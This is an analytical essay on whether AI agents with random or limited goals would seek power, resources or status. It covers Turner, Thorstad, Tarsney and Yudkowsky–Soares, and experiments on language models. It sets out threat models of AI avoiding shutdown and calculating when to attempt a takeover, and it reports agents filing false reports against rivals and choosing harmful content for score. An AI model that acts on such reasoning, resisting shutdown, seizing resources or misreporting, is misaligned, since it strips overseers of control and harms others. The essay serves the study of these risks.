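| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two of the three end states. If it led to 99 of 100 end states, it would be best in 99% of cases.

In the theorem, "most" means that, for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the move that keeps more options open, or at least do not count against it. This proportion of mathematical possibilities would tell us how many real AIs behave this way only if developers were equally likely to produce each reassignment.

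Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one toy environment they raised "at least half" to "at least three-quarters", and they suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. They also extended the theorem to agents that don't optimize, including those that choose randomly among good-enough options. Turner has since added a note to a post about the earlier theorems, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, warning that reward functions aren't goals and real policies aren't optimal.

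The step from keeping options open to gathering resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues expected, but didn't prove, that optimal agents who care enough about the future would usually gather resources at the expense of every other agent around them.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the literature conflates three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's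 welfare. An unlimited drive for resources is much closer to the last claim than to the first, because it requires that nothing else the agent values ever outweighs getting more.

Thorstad makes three objections to treating the theorem as evidence for the strongest claim. One is that "power" in the theorem only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Defenders of the claim can accept this, since they argue that the danger doesn't depend on the goal. But they still need a separate argument that the agent's best position is one that leaves little for anyone else.

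Another objection is that the result depends on how states are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example above, splitting "off" into ten dream states would make entering Dreamland best in ten cases out of twelve. An intelligent agent would presumably notice that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, as Thorstad agrees. But then we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states. A defender could say that, unlike Dreamland, extra compute leads to outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals. That is plausible, but it relies on knowing something about actual goals, and the theorem was meant to work without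 that knowledge.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that reassigning an agent's values may produce values the agent could not easily have had. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of reassignments that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

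Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have a partial answer, which Clark summarizes. They consider only goals compatible with an agent's training, rather than all possible goals, and argue that an agent that learns one of these is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The disagreement is then about how much training determines an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad thinks that broad training determines a lot of it. As part of his evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do, but this answer does show that the model can recognize limits that its instructions leave out.

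He makes a similar point about misaligned AIs, meaning those with goals their developers didn't intend. An AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but no threat. To pose the relevant danger, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that achievable progress on it would outweigh the harm. An AI whose utility is linear in resources could meet the second condition, because a large enough gain in resources would outweigh any fixed concern for others.

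### What random desires predict

Gallow grants more to the other side. He supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent called Sia wants, treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices would be rational for it. He also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is worth pursuing. For example, being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

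In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. This is because the good and bad in an act's possible results tend to average out when there are several of them, so an act with a more certain result is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain result scores 1, and an act with four equally likely results scores 0.5. The effect on Sia's choice can be small. In one illustration, the chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

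Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's current desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered five different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first is its favourite only one time in five, so it will usually wait. This second bias can work against survival. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice of whether to play, while the safe option ends the game, Sia is more likely to play. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

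Defenders of the theory can object that many of these choices are single decisions with fixed consequences, so Sia has no later chance to use what it gathered. When Gallow adds later stages, he finds a preference for more choices, much as Turner and colleagues did.

A deeper disagreement is about what random desires concern. In the other models, taking extra chips and leaving them switched off can lead to the same outcome as never taking them, which is why having more can't be worse. Gallow lets Sia also care about how it reached the outcome. It might dislike having taken the chips, and then the larger set of plans no longer contains the smaller one. This is more realistic, since people care about how they get things. But if we know nothing about an agent's desires, it is as likely to enjoy taking chips as to dislike it.

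Clark tries to avoid relying on random desires, with an argument that needs no assumption about how common different goals are. For any goal that takes time to achieve, being shut down early makes success less likely, so an agent that is certain of its goal and its own competence has a reason to make shutdown less likely. This more directly supports a motive to secure permission to run, which is one of an AI's basic needs, than a motive to accumulate chips. The argument also fails for an agent that thinks its overseers might know better. Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

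### When power predicts behavior

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state precisely what is right in the convergence thesis. His agent maximizes expected utility and faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. At each point it can bring about certain "lotteries", each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. More power means a wider range of lotteries to choose from. Tarsney assumes only that the agent's utility function favours no outcome in advance, that no function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

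He proves a different result for each of four definitions of "a wider range".

| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that an agent with random goals chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and others besides | Above 50% |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift some probability from any outcome to any other | 100% |
| The other's lotteries after swapping the names of some outcomes, and others besides | At least 50% |
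| The other's lotteries after such a swap, with room to shift some probability from any outcome to any other | Above 50% |

Money, energy and compute might fit the second row, if having more of them raises the chance of achieving any goal the agent could have. Tarsney regards this as a considerable idealization, because nearly every real choice rules out some possibilities. He still defends the results by comparing them to I. J. Good's theorem that free information is never harmful, which is useful even though information is hardly ever free.

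He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't rank the two positions in a way that predicts an agent's choice without knowing which kind of agent it is.

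The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because no position could be much better, whatever the agent's goals. It predicts much less about agents among many others of similar strength, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about", which weakens Gallow's point that random desires often give no better than even odds.

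Power in Tarsney's sense isn't always rival, meaning that one agent's having it doesn't always leave less for others. If friends ordering pizza would each go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly rival when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Computer chips and energy are rival even among agents who would defer to each other.

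### How much will an agent pay?

The theory gives fairly strong grounds for thinking that more resources are usually useful to an agent that still has something to achieve. It doesn't settle how much the agent will give up or risk to get them, or how much harm it will do.

How strongly an agent seeks more resources depends on the shape of its utility function and, if that function is bounded, on how much the agent already has. Suppose an agent can try to double its resources but will lose everything if it fails. With linear utility, it will try whenever the chance of failure is below 50%, however rich it is. With the bounded function 1 − e^(−0.1*w*), where *w* is the agent's resources, the threshold is about 27% for an agent with 10 units and about 1 in 22,000 for an agent with 100.

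The same reasoning applies to harming others. Once the bounded agent has 100 units, gaining the rest of the universe would be worth less than 0.00005 to it. If it counted some harm to people as a loss of 0.0001, it would not cause that harm for any amount of resources. The linear agent would cause any harm it counted as a fixed loss if it gained enough resources by doing so.

Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition is therefore strongest where an agent loses almost nothing by taking more, as might be true of stars that nobody owns. Even the bounded agent would keep expanding there to gain its last 0.00005. The case is much weaker where the resources already belong to someone who would resist or whom the agent cares about, unless the agent's utility is close to linear in resources or the agent is nearly certain to win.

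## Can an agent with a limited goal ever be satisfied?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that limiting an agent's goal would help much. An agent that wants ten paperclips does look much safer than one that wants as many as possible, because the second will never have enough resources. But their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page of the book's online supplement, they ask whether such an AI might get what it wants and then leave people alone, and they answer "Probably not."

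People's desire for oxygen can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. The desire to improve the world is much harder to satisfy, and someone with both desires always wants more of something. The same is true of any agent with at least one insatiable desire. Even an agent whose desires can all be satisfied might never be certain that it had satisfied them, and could keep spending resources to become slightly more confident. Or it might want to protect something until the end of time, and keep building defences in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now.

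According to Yudkowsky and Soares, even an AI that cared only about painting one particular car red could probably find uses for more energy. It could make extra sure that the car was red and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

### How much certainty is worth buying?

The certainty argument is older than the book. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes an agent that only wants to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still does better by checking that there are ten than by stopping. Soares gave a similar example in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017), a talk at Google on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An enchanted broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it acts to maximize its expected score. If it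 is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and it has "extra resources lying around", it will use them to raise that probability.

The broom scores points for a full cauldron, not for knowing that the cauldron is full, so another check helps only if a bad result would lead the broom to fetch more water. Tarsney's results imply that agents with many different goals will tend to gather information when it is free, but free information can be worthless. If an agent has no paint left and no way to get more, it gains nothing from looking at the car again.

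When acquiring resources has a downside, the agent has to weigh it against the reduced chance of failure. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and each unit of resources reduces the agent's utility by *c*. If holding *r* units leaves a chance *f*(*r*) of failure, the agent chooses *r* to maximize 1 − *f*(*r*) − *cr*. Like the bounded agent earlier, it stops when another unit isn't worth acquiring, which here means that the unit would reduce the chance of failure by less than *c*.

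If the chance of failure with *r* units of resources is e^(−*r*), each extra unit removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. The agent stops when e^(−*r*) equals *c*, the penalty for each unit, which gives *r* = ln(1/*c*). With a penalty of 0.001 per unit, it stops at about 7 units. If the penalty falls a million-fold, it stops at about 21. The penalty would have to fall to about 10⁻⁴³⁴ for the agent to want 1,000 units.

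If the chance of failure is 1/*r* (for *r* above 1), it falls much more slowly as the agent gains resources. The agent stops when 1/*r*² = *c*, so *r* = 1/√*c*, and the same fall in cost raises its holdings from about 32 units to 31,600. Both agents have the same modest goal, and neither is ever certain of success.

Either curve could be realistic. Independent inspections that each miss a hidden fault 37% of the time give the exponential curve, because the chances of missing it multiply. But the agent may not know how hard the fault is to find. The chance that *r* inspections all miss a given fault is e^(−*λr*), where *λ* is higher for faults that are easier to find. If the agent's beliefs about *λ* follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the overall chance of missing the fault is 1/(1 + *r*), which is close to 1/*r* when *r* is large. The agent soon finds the easy faults, so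 any fault that remains is probably hard to find.

Permanent uncertainty makes an agent insatiable only if more resources keep reducing that uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent misunderstands what "red" means, in a way that none of its own tests could reveal. It would never be certain, but it would have no reason to spend resources on that part of its doubt.

### What the next unit costs

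As the amount an agent must give up for each unit approaches zero, its holdings grow without limit on both curves. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about an agent that can take more without giving anything up. The broom can do this because its extra resources are already lying around. Getting resources from elsewhere usually requires giving something up, even when no money is involved.

One such cost is the risk of provoking others. Suppose chips are free, but each extra chip the agent takes adds a one-in-a-million chance that people notice and shut it down before it succeeds. Since success is worth 1, this risk alone makes *c* about 0.000001. The agent stops at about 14 chips if its doubt shrinks exponentially and at about 1,000 if it shrinks as 1/*r*. Cheaper manufacturing doesn't reduce this risk, but it would fall if the agent became too powerful to stop.

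Katja Grace makes a broader version of this objection in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She thinks that for almost any human goal, including her own hopes for romance, taking over the universe would take far too much effort to be worth considering. An AI might find it easier than a person would, but whether it would be easy enough to be worthwhile is, in her words, a "quantitative empirical question", and the answer could change as AIs become more capable.

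The size of a unit also matters. If the agent needs a warehouse of equipment to remove 63% of its doubt, 21 units is a modest amount. If it needs as much material as the Earth contains, 21 units is about ten times the material in the solar system's four rocky planets combined. The agent's demand can therefore be very large even though it hardly responds to price.

The goal's deadline also matters. An agent that wants the car to be red at noon on Friday has no use for resources that arrive on Saturday. Grace gives the example of someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game and so shouldn't use up the clock acquiring resources to invest in better chess. An agent that wants the car to be red forever, however, needs paint and guards for as long as it can keep them supplied. Grace doubts that developers have much economic incentive to give AIs goals that stretch over centuries, though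 she allows that such goals might arise by accident.

### Defence against a frightened neighbour

An agent can want more resources for defence than for checking, because the amount it needs for defence depends on what others have. Suppose an agent has *r* units, its rival has *s* units, and the agent keeps its car red with probability *r*/(*r* + *s*). If the rival always has one unit, the chance of failure is 1/(*r* + 1), and the agent acquires about as much as it did when its doubt shrank in proportion to 1/*r*.

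Suppose the rival also has a car to protect and is just as afraid. Each agent keeps buying until another unit would add less than *c* to its chance of success, which happens when *s*/(*r* + *s*)² = *c*. Since the agents are alike, each ends up with 1/(4*c*) units.

| Chance of failure | Units held if each costs 0.001 | Units held if each costs a millionth as much |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−*r*) | 7 | 21 |
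| 1/*r* | 32 | 31,600 |
| *s*/(*r* + *s*), with an equally frightened rival | 250 | 250 million |

Neither agent wants the other's car, but when the cost of resources falls by a factor of a million, each agent holds a million times as much. Each still spends a quarter of what its car is worth and has a 50% chance of failure, the same as if both had bought one unit. This is the arms race that Hobbes feared, and it occurs here between two agents with very limited goals.

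The model assumes that whatever protects one car also threatens the other. Locks and better paint protect a car without threatening the other, so agents that can defend themselves without becoming more dangerous would need far fewer resources.

The aliens in the supplement give an agent less reason to buy defence than a nearby rival does, because they may not exist. If an agent puts the chance of an attacker with one unit at one in a million, it has a millionth of the reason to buy each unit of defence that it would have if it were sure the attacker was coming. At the lower cost in the table, it would stop at about 31 units instead of 31,600.

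### One want without a limit

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be fully satisfied. That is plausible, since if an AI had 100 wants and each had an independent 1% chance of being insatiable, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. They conclude that one such want is enough for the AI to prefer to use all the universe's remaining resources.

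This follows if "remaining" means resources that are idle and can be taken without giving anything up. Even a very weak want can determine how the AI uses those resources, because the AI doesn't want them for anything else. Whether the AI would risk what it already has to get more is a separate question.

Suppose the agent from earlier has plenty to meet its satiable wants with its 55 units, and that it also has a faint desire for more resources. Its satiable wants are worth 1 in total. It can try to seize a larger stock, but if it fails, it loses everything and scores 0. The table shows how confident of winning it must be before it tries, if holding *w* units adds either 0.001 × *w* or 0.001 × log₁₀(1 + *w*) to its utility.

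| Stock if it wins | Confidence needed, linear extra want | Confidence needed, logarithmic extra want |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 96% | 99.97% |
| 10,000 units | 10% | 99.8% |
| 1 million units | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Both agents are insatiable, since neither extra want has a ceiling. When the prize is 100 units, both are cautious, whereas an agent with *only* a linear want would try for it at any chance of success above 55%. When the prize is a million units, the linear want outweighs everything else its agent cares about, and that agent will accept almost certain ruin for a small chance of winning. Thorstad calls this sort of misalignment "rapid swamping". The logarithmic agent stays cautious at every prize size in the table.

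A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, relies on the same caution. It proposes that developers give AIs whatever they want that takes few resources to provide, such as a high score on a task, as long as the developers don't catch them undermining human control. An AI that already gets 99% of what it could hope for has little to gain from a takeover and a lot to lose. If all its unintended wants are this easy to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep satisfying them. That threshold is 99% for an AI that fully trusts the developers and 49.5% for one that thinks they are only 50% likely to keep their word.

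The post also describes how satisfying an AI could backfire. Suppose that 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a harmful ambition. Once the developers have satisfied the 90%, the AI's efforts go almost entirely towards the ambition, much as well-fed subjects have more time to organise a rebellion. Because of the 90%, the AI would still fear being caught, so it would be more careful than an AI with only the ambition. Redwood Research accepts that the approach could fail with an AI that overestimates its chances, and that it probably won't work once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

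A system with a limited overall goal can also have a part that is never satisfied. Soares gives the example of a subprocess that tries to optimize the system's use of memory. If nobody understands the system well enough to notice such a part, the limited goal may not stop the system from seeking more resources.

Adding up wants is only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they call it a simplification of a claim about how planning works. They think a mind that keeps pushing the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little and then stops. They also argue, in *Can we just make it lazy?*, that an easily satisfied AI might build a harder-working one to do its job.

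Unlike lazy agents, the agents in the calculations above push as hard as they can towards the best balance between success and the drawbacks of pursuing it. They stop because going further would make things worse by their own standards. Delegation can still upset that balance if the only drawback is the agent's own effort, because a tireless servant lets the agent pursue more success with almost no effort of its own. Delegation helps less if the drawback is the danger of provoking others, who will also object to the servant's hoarding.

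### Satisfied agents and bystanders

An AI that eventually wants nothing more could still do great harm before it reaches that point. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it might not be satisfied until it has a whole galaxy, and that people might be competing for that galaxy or appear to be. Even if it needs only a few solar systems, it will start on Earth, where the nearest materials are. It could meet its goals and leave the planet habitable, but if it doesn't care about people at all, it has no reason to make that effort.

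They compare this to how humans treat chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and few wish them harm, but people destroy their habitat because they also want land and wood. Having plenty of land elsewhere doesn't stop them, since they can use both. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The comparison is less apt for an AI that is truly satiable, because at some point it would stop taking more. But satiation limits only how much an agent takes, so a satiable AI could still take others' resources first.

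People might also be a threat to the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another. This complicates Redwood Research's reply that a satisfied AI has too much to lose from attempting a takeover, because it could also lose everything by leaving people alone. If it would lose everything in a failed takeover or to a rival AI, it will attempt a takeover when it thinks failure is less likely than being destroyed by a rival that people build. Making the AI more satisfied doesn't change this choice, because it gives the AI equally more to lose in both cases. Developers would have to make the AI safer from rivals or make a takeover less likely to succeed.

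Other researchers who take the danger seriously expect less complete destruction. Ryan Greenblatt thinks a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone (*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Redwood Research). A commenter on Soares's post put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at more like 50% than 99%. Both are personal judgements about a speculative question, and neither is specifically about satiable AIs.

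A satiable AI might spare people even if it cared about them only slightly, since it would give up very little by doing so. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, argues that this slight concern would probably be the wrong kind. An AI's other preferences could distort it, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples show that slight concern can go wrong in many ways, but not how likely any of these failures is.

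## Would status keep agents competing when everything else is plentiful?

A positional good is something whose value depends on having more of it than others or ranking higher than they do. Agents that want such goods may keep competing even when all their other wants are easily satisfied.

### Why growth can't create more first places

The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people accumulate wealth largely to show others that they have it. He thought a community might one day produce enough for everyone's comfort, but never enough for everyone to be richer than their neighbours.

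In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" for things such as top jobs and secluded houses, which an economy can't mass-produce. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and they all get tired. Degrees can work the same way. If employers use them only to rank candidates and everyone studies for an extra year, the same people get the same jobs a year later.

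In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) score income rank as (*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *i* is a person's place from the bottom among *N* people. The poorest person scores 0, the richest scores 1, and the average is always 0.5. Nobody's score changes if every income rises tenfold.

Status is relative, so when one person rises, someone else falls. The economist Robert Frank calls the resulting harm a positional externality. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, he argues that it often includes large economic costs as well as hurt feelings. For example, if the best schools are in the most expensive areas, parents who don't keep up with other people's spending on houses will send their children to worse schools, even if they don't care about status. Frank proposes charging for this harm much as governments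 charge for pollution.

### A race that uses up all the growth

Suppose each agent has an income of *m* units, spends *x* of them on its position and uses the rest for everything else. It values the result at

ln(*m* − *x*) + *s*(*x* − *x̄*),

where *x̄* is the others' average spending on position and *s* is how much the agent cares about its lead. Another unit spent on position adds *s*, but takes away a unit of ordinary use worth about 1/(*m* − *x*). The agent does best when these are equal, so it keeps 1/*s* units for ordinary use and spends *x* = *m* − 1/*s* on position.

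If *s* is 1 and all the agents have the same income, each always keeps one unit for ordinary use and spends the rest competing for status, but none gains status over the others.

| Income | Spent on position | Ordinary use | Value to each agent | Value if all agreed to spend nothing on position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 4.61 |

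Growth makes the agents no better off in this model, and they lose more by racing as they get richer. But an agreement to stop wouldn't hold without enforcement. If every agent has 10 units and the others spend nothing on position, an agent that breaks the agreement and spends 9 gets a value of 9 instead of 2.30. Because the best *x* doesn't depend on what the others do, an agent would race even if it trusted them completely.

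Agents with incomes below 1/*s* don't compete for status. If *s* is 0.1, an agent with an income of 5 units spends nothing on position, while an agent with 100 spends 90. Abundance can therefore start a status race among agents that were previously too poor to join one.

The result depends on each extra unit of lead being worth as much as the last. If agents instead care about the ratio of their spending to the others', so that the second term is *s* ln(*x*/*x̄*), they spend a fixed share of their income on position. With *s* = 1 the share is half, which leaves 5 units for ordinary use at an income of 10 and 50 at an income of 100. If coming first is never worth more than one unit to an agent, the agent won't spend more than one unit on it, and nearly all the growth goes to ordinary use. Agents may therefore spend all, some or almost none of the surplus on status, depending on how they value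 a lead.

The model also treats spending on position as lost, which isn't true of money bid for a famous painting.

### How much do people care about rank?

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between earning more than others and earning a larger income that was less than everyone else's. For example, they could have $50,000 while others had $25,000, or $100,000 while others had $200,000. Harvard Magazine reports that 48% preferred the smaller income with the higher rank.

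This doesn't prove that half of them cared about status for its own sake. Someone who earns $100,000 among people with $200,000 may be outbid for the best houses, and might prefer the smaller income for that reason. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* finds that answers to such questions depend on how researchers structure the survey and on what respondents know. It argues that people's actual choices show an interest in real income rather than relative income.

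People seem to care about rank more for some goods than for others. *Mea Culpa*, the economist Robin Hanson's round-up of surveys, cites a random sample of Swedes who on average cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not their leisure or the safety of their cars. If people cared about rank equally for every good, that concern would give them no reason to give up one good for another. But if they care about rank for cars and not for leisure, they may all work longer hours to buy better cars, and end up with less free time and the same rank as before.

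Other researchers measure happiness instead of choices. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2004) combined two waves of an American survey from 1987 to 1994 with estimates of average earnings in areas of about 150,000 people. The main analysis used 8,944 observations of people who were married or living with a partner. Among people with similar incomes, those with richer neighbours were less happy, especially if they often socialized with those neighbours.

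Luttmer's estimates suggest that doubling a household's income raises happiness by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, while doubling the neighbours' earnings lowers it by about 0.19. If everyone's income doubled, about three-quarters of the gain would disappear. These figures use household income predicted from the couple's occupations and industries, to reduce the effect of errors in reported income. The difference between the two effects isn't statistically significant, so the data can't rule out that the whole gain would disappear.

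Luttmer's evidence is weaker when he follows the same people over time. The estimated effect of neighbours' earnings is about as large but much less certain, and for people who stayed in the same area it is too imprecise to be informative. Rich neighbours can also be useful, for example by paying for better public services. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used American data on happiness and health to separate such effects, and linked richer people nearby with higher well-being and richer people in the wider region with lower well-being.

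Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues compared the effects of income and income rank on how people rated their lives, using answers from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income distribution went with an increase of 0.97 points on a ten-point scale. Income itself had no clear effect once the analysis included rank. In 79 of 88 countries, a model that only counted how many people earn more or less than someone fitted the data better than models that allowed for the size of the gaps. If people want rank rather than the largest possible lead, they have less reason than the agents in the table to keep spending once they are first.

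But the evidence that rank matters more than income is less secure than it looks. Within a country, income and rank are almost perfectly correlated, so the researchers could separate their effects only by comparing countries. They adjusted for things that richer countries tend to have more of, such as health spending, which may have removed some of the benefit of being rich. Without those adjustments, income had a clear effect. When they adjusted incomes for household size, rank no longer had a clear effect. They suggest this is because people compare visible incomes, but the change also shows that the result depends on how one measures rank.

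A much larger review by Jacinth Tan and colleagues covers 357 studies and more than 2.3 million people. Singapore Management University reports that happiness was more strongly linked to how people ranked themselves than to their actual income or education. This isn't strong evidence that rank makes people happy, because cheerful people may rate both their rank and their happiness higher.

Hirsch expected positional goods to matter more as societies grew richer, as they do in the model above. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) tested this in 101 countries and found instead that relative income had less effect on life satisfaction in rich countries than in poor ones, while absolute income had more. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues don't settle the matter, because their results section reports a stronger link with rank in poorer countries and their discussion reports a weaker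 one.

People probably do care about rank, but there is little sign that growth turns entirely into a status race. The happiness studies also don't show how much people would give up to rise in rank, which determines how hard they compete.

### Have language models acquired a taste for status?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up a human desire for status. Later training could strengthen or remove that desire.

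In *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), eight language models chose how many points they and another model would get. In one version, a model could take 5 points while the other got 7, or take 4 while the other got 2. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini took the 4, and its stated reason was to keep "a favorable margin". The models differed a lot. Grok-3-mini mostly put its own points first, while Llama-4-Maverick sometimes gave up points to hurt the other model.

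A standard formula for such choices subtracts *α* from an agent's own points for each point it is behind and *β* for each point it is ahead. The first option is then worth 5 − 2*α* and the second 4 − 2*β*, so an agent should take the second only if *α* exceeds *β* by more than 0.5. People usually have a higher *α* than *β*. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma showed the reverse when it played a game about dividing money, with a *β* of about 0.54 and a lower *α*. It should therefore take the 5 points and let the other model have 7.

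The same choice can also have different motives. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral-Small the most cooperative model, although it also reliably took the 4 points, describing this as fair. A rule about fairness could explain other apparently competitive behaviour. In *Outraged AI* (2025), language models could pay to punish people for dividing 30 units unequally. The models punished a 16–14 split about as often as a 20–10 split, whereas human participants punished more often as the split became more unequal.

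There are other reasons not to treat these choices as evidence of a stable taste. The prompts in *neuralFOMO* described the game as an evaluation and told models whether they were ahead or behind, so a model might have treated winning as its task. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models changed how much they cooperated when researchers multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's choices may reflect errors, randomness and its reading of the task as well as its preferences.

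Models respond to rank. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of a small OpenAI model rate film reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. When the prompt called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior did so in 24%. When Barkett paired different models and gave the weaker one the senior title, the titles made no difference. The experiment shows that models defer to rank but not that they want it, because neither copy could do anything to gain a higher title.

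### Caring about rank without vanity

A developer can give an agent a reason to seek rank just by rewarding it for beating others. Suppose 64 users each cast one vote among 16 marketing agents, and each agent's reward is its number of votes. The average reward is 4 however good the agents' posts are. Removing half the agents raises the average for the rest to 8. An agent can gain as much from getting rid of rivals as from doing its job better.

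In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents in simulations much like this. The agents could report rivals for breaking rules, and any report removed its target immediately. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. When agents competed for users, these agents filed a much higher proportion of false reports than the others, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones. When agents shared a fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for everyone else.

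So the bad agents seem to have acted for their own gain rather than from a general wish to bring others down. The well-behaved agents had the same competitive rewards but mostly reported honestly. Comparative rewards give an agent an incentive to misreport, but whether it does so depends on what else it learned in training.

An agent can also pursue a score in which it has no stake. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had models choose memes to post for "karma", a score based on upvotes and downvotes. Ten models chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often on average when their continued participation depended on reaching a target. When three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they chose harmful memes about 9 points more often still, so concern for their own standing can't explain the behaviour.

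Agents may also want relative strength for security or bargaining. The arms race between the two car-painting agents was an example of the first. For the second, suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and that if they can't agree, they can secure *d*₁ and *d*₂ units by other means. In a standard model of bargaining, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains, so the first agent gets

*d*₁ + (100 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = 50 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

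Only the difference between the agents' fallbacks affects the split. If each unit an agent spends improves its fallback by one unit, this spending has the same effect as the status term in the earlier model with *s* = 1/2. If each agent starts with 10 units and values its winnings linearly, each keeps 2 for ordinary use and spends 8 on its fallback. They then split the 100 units equally, as they would have if neither had spent anything.

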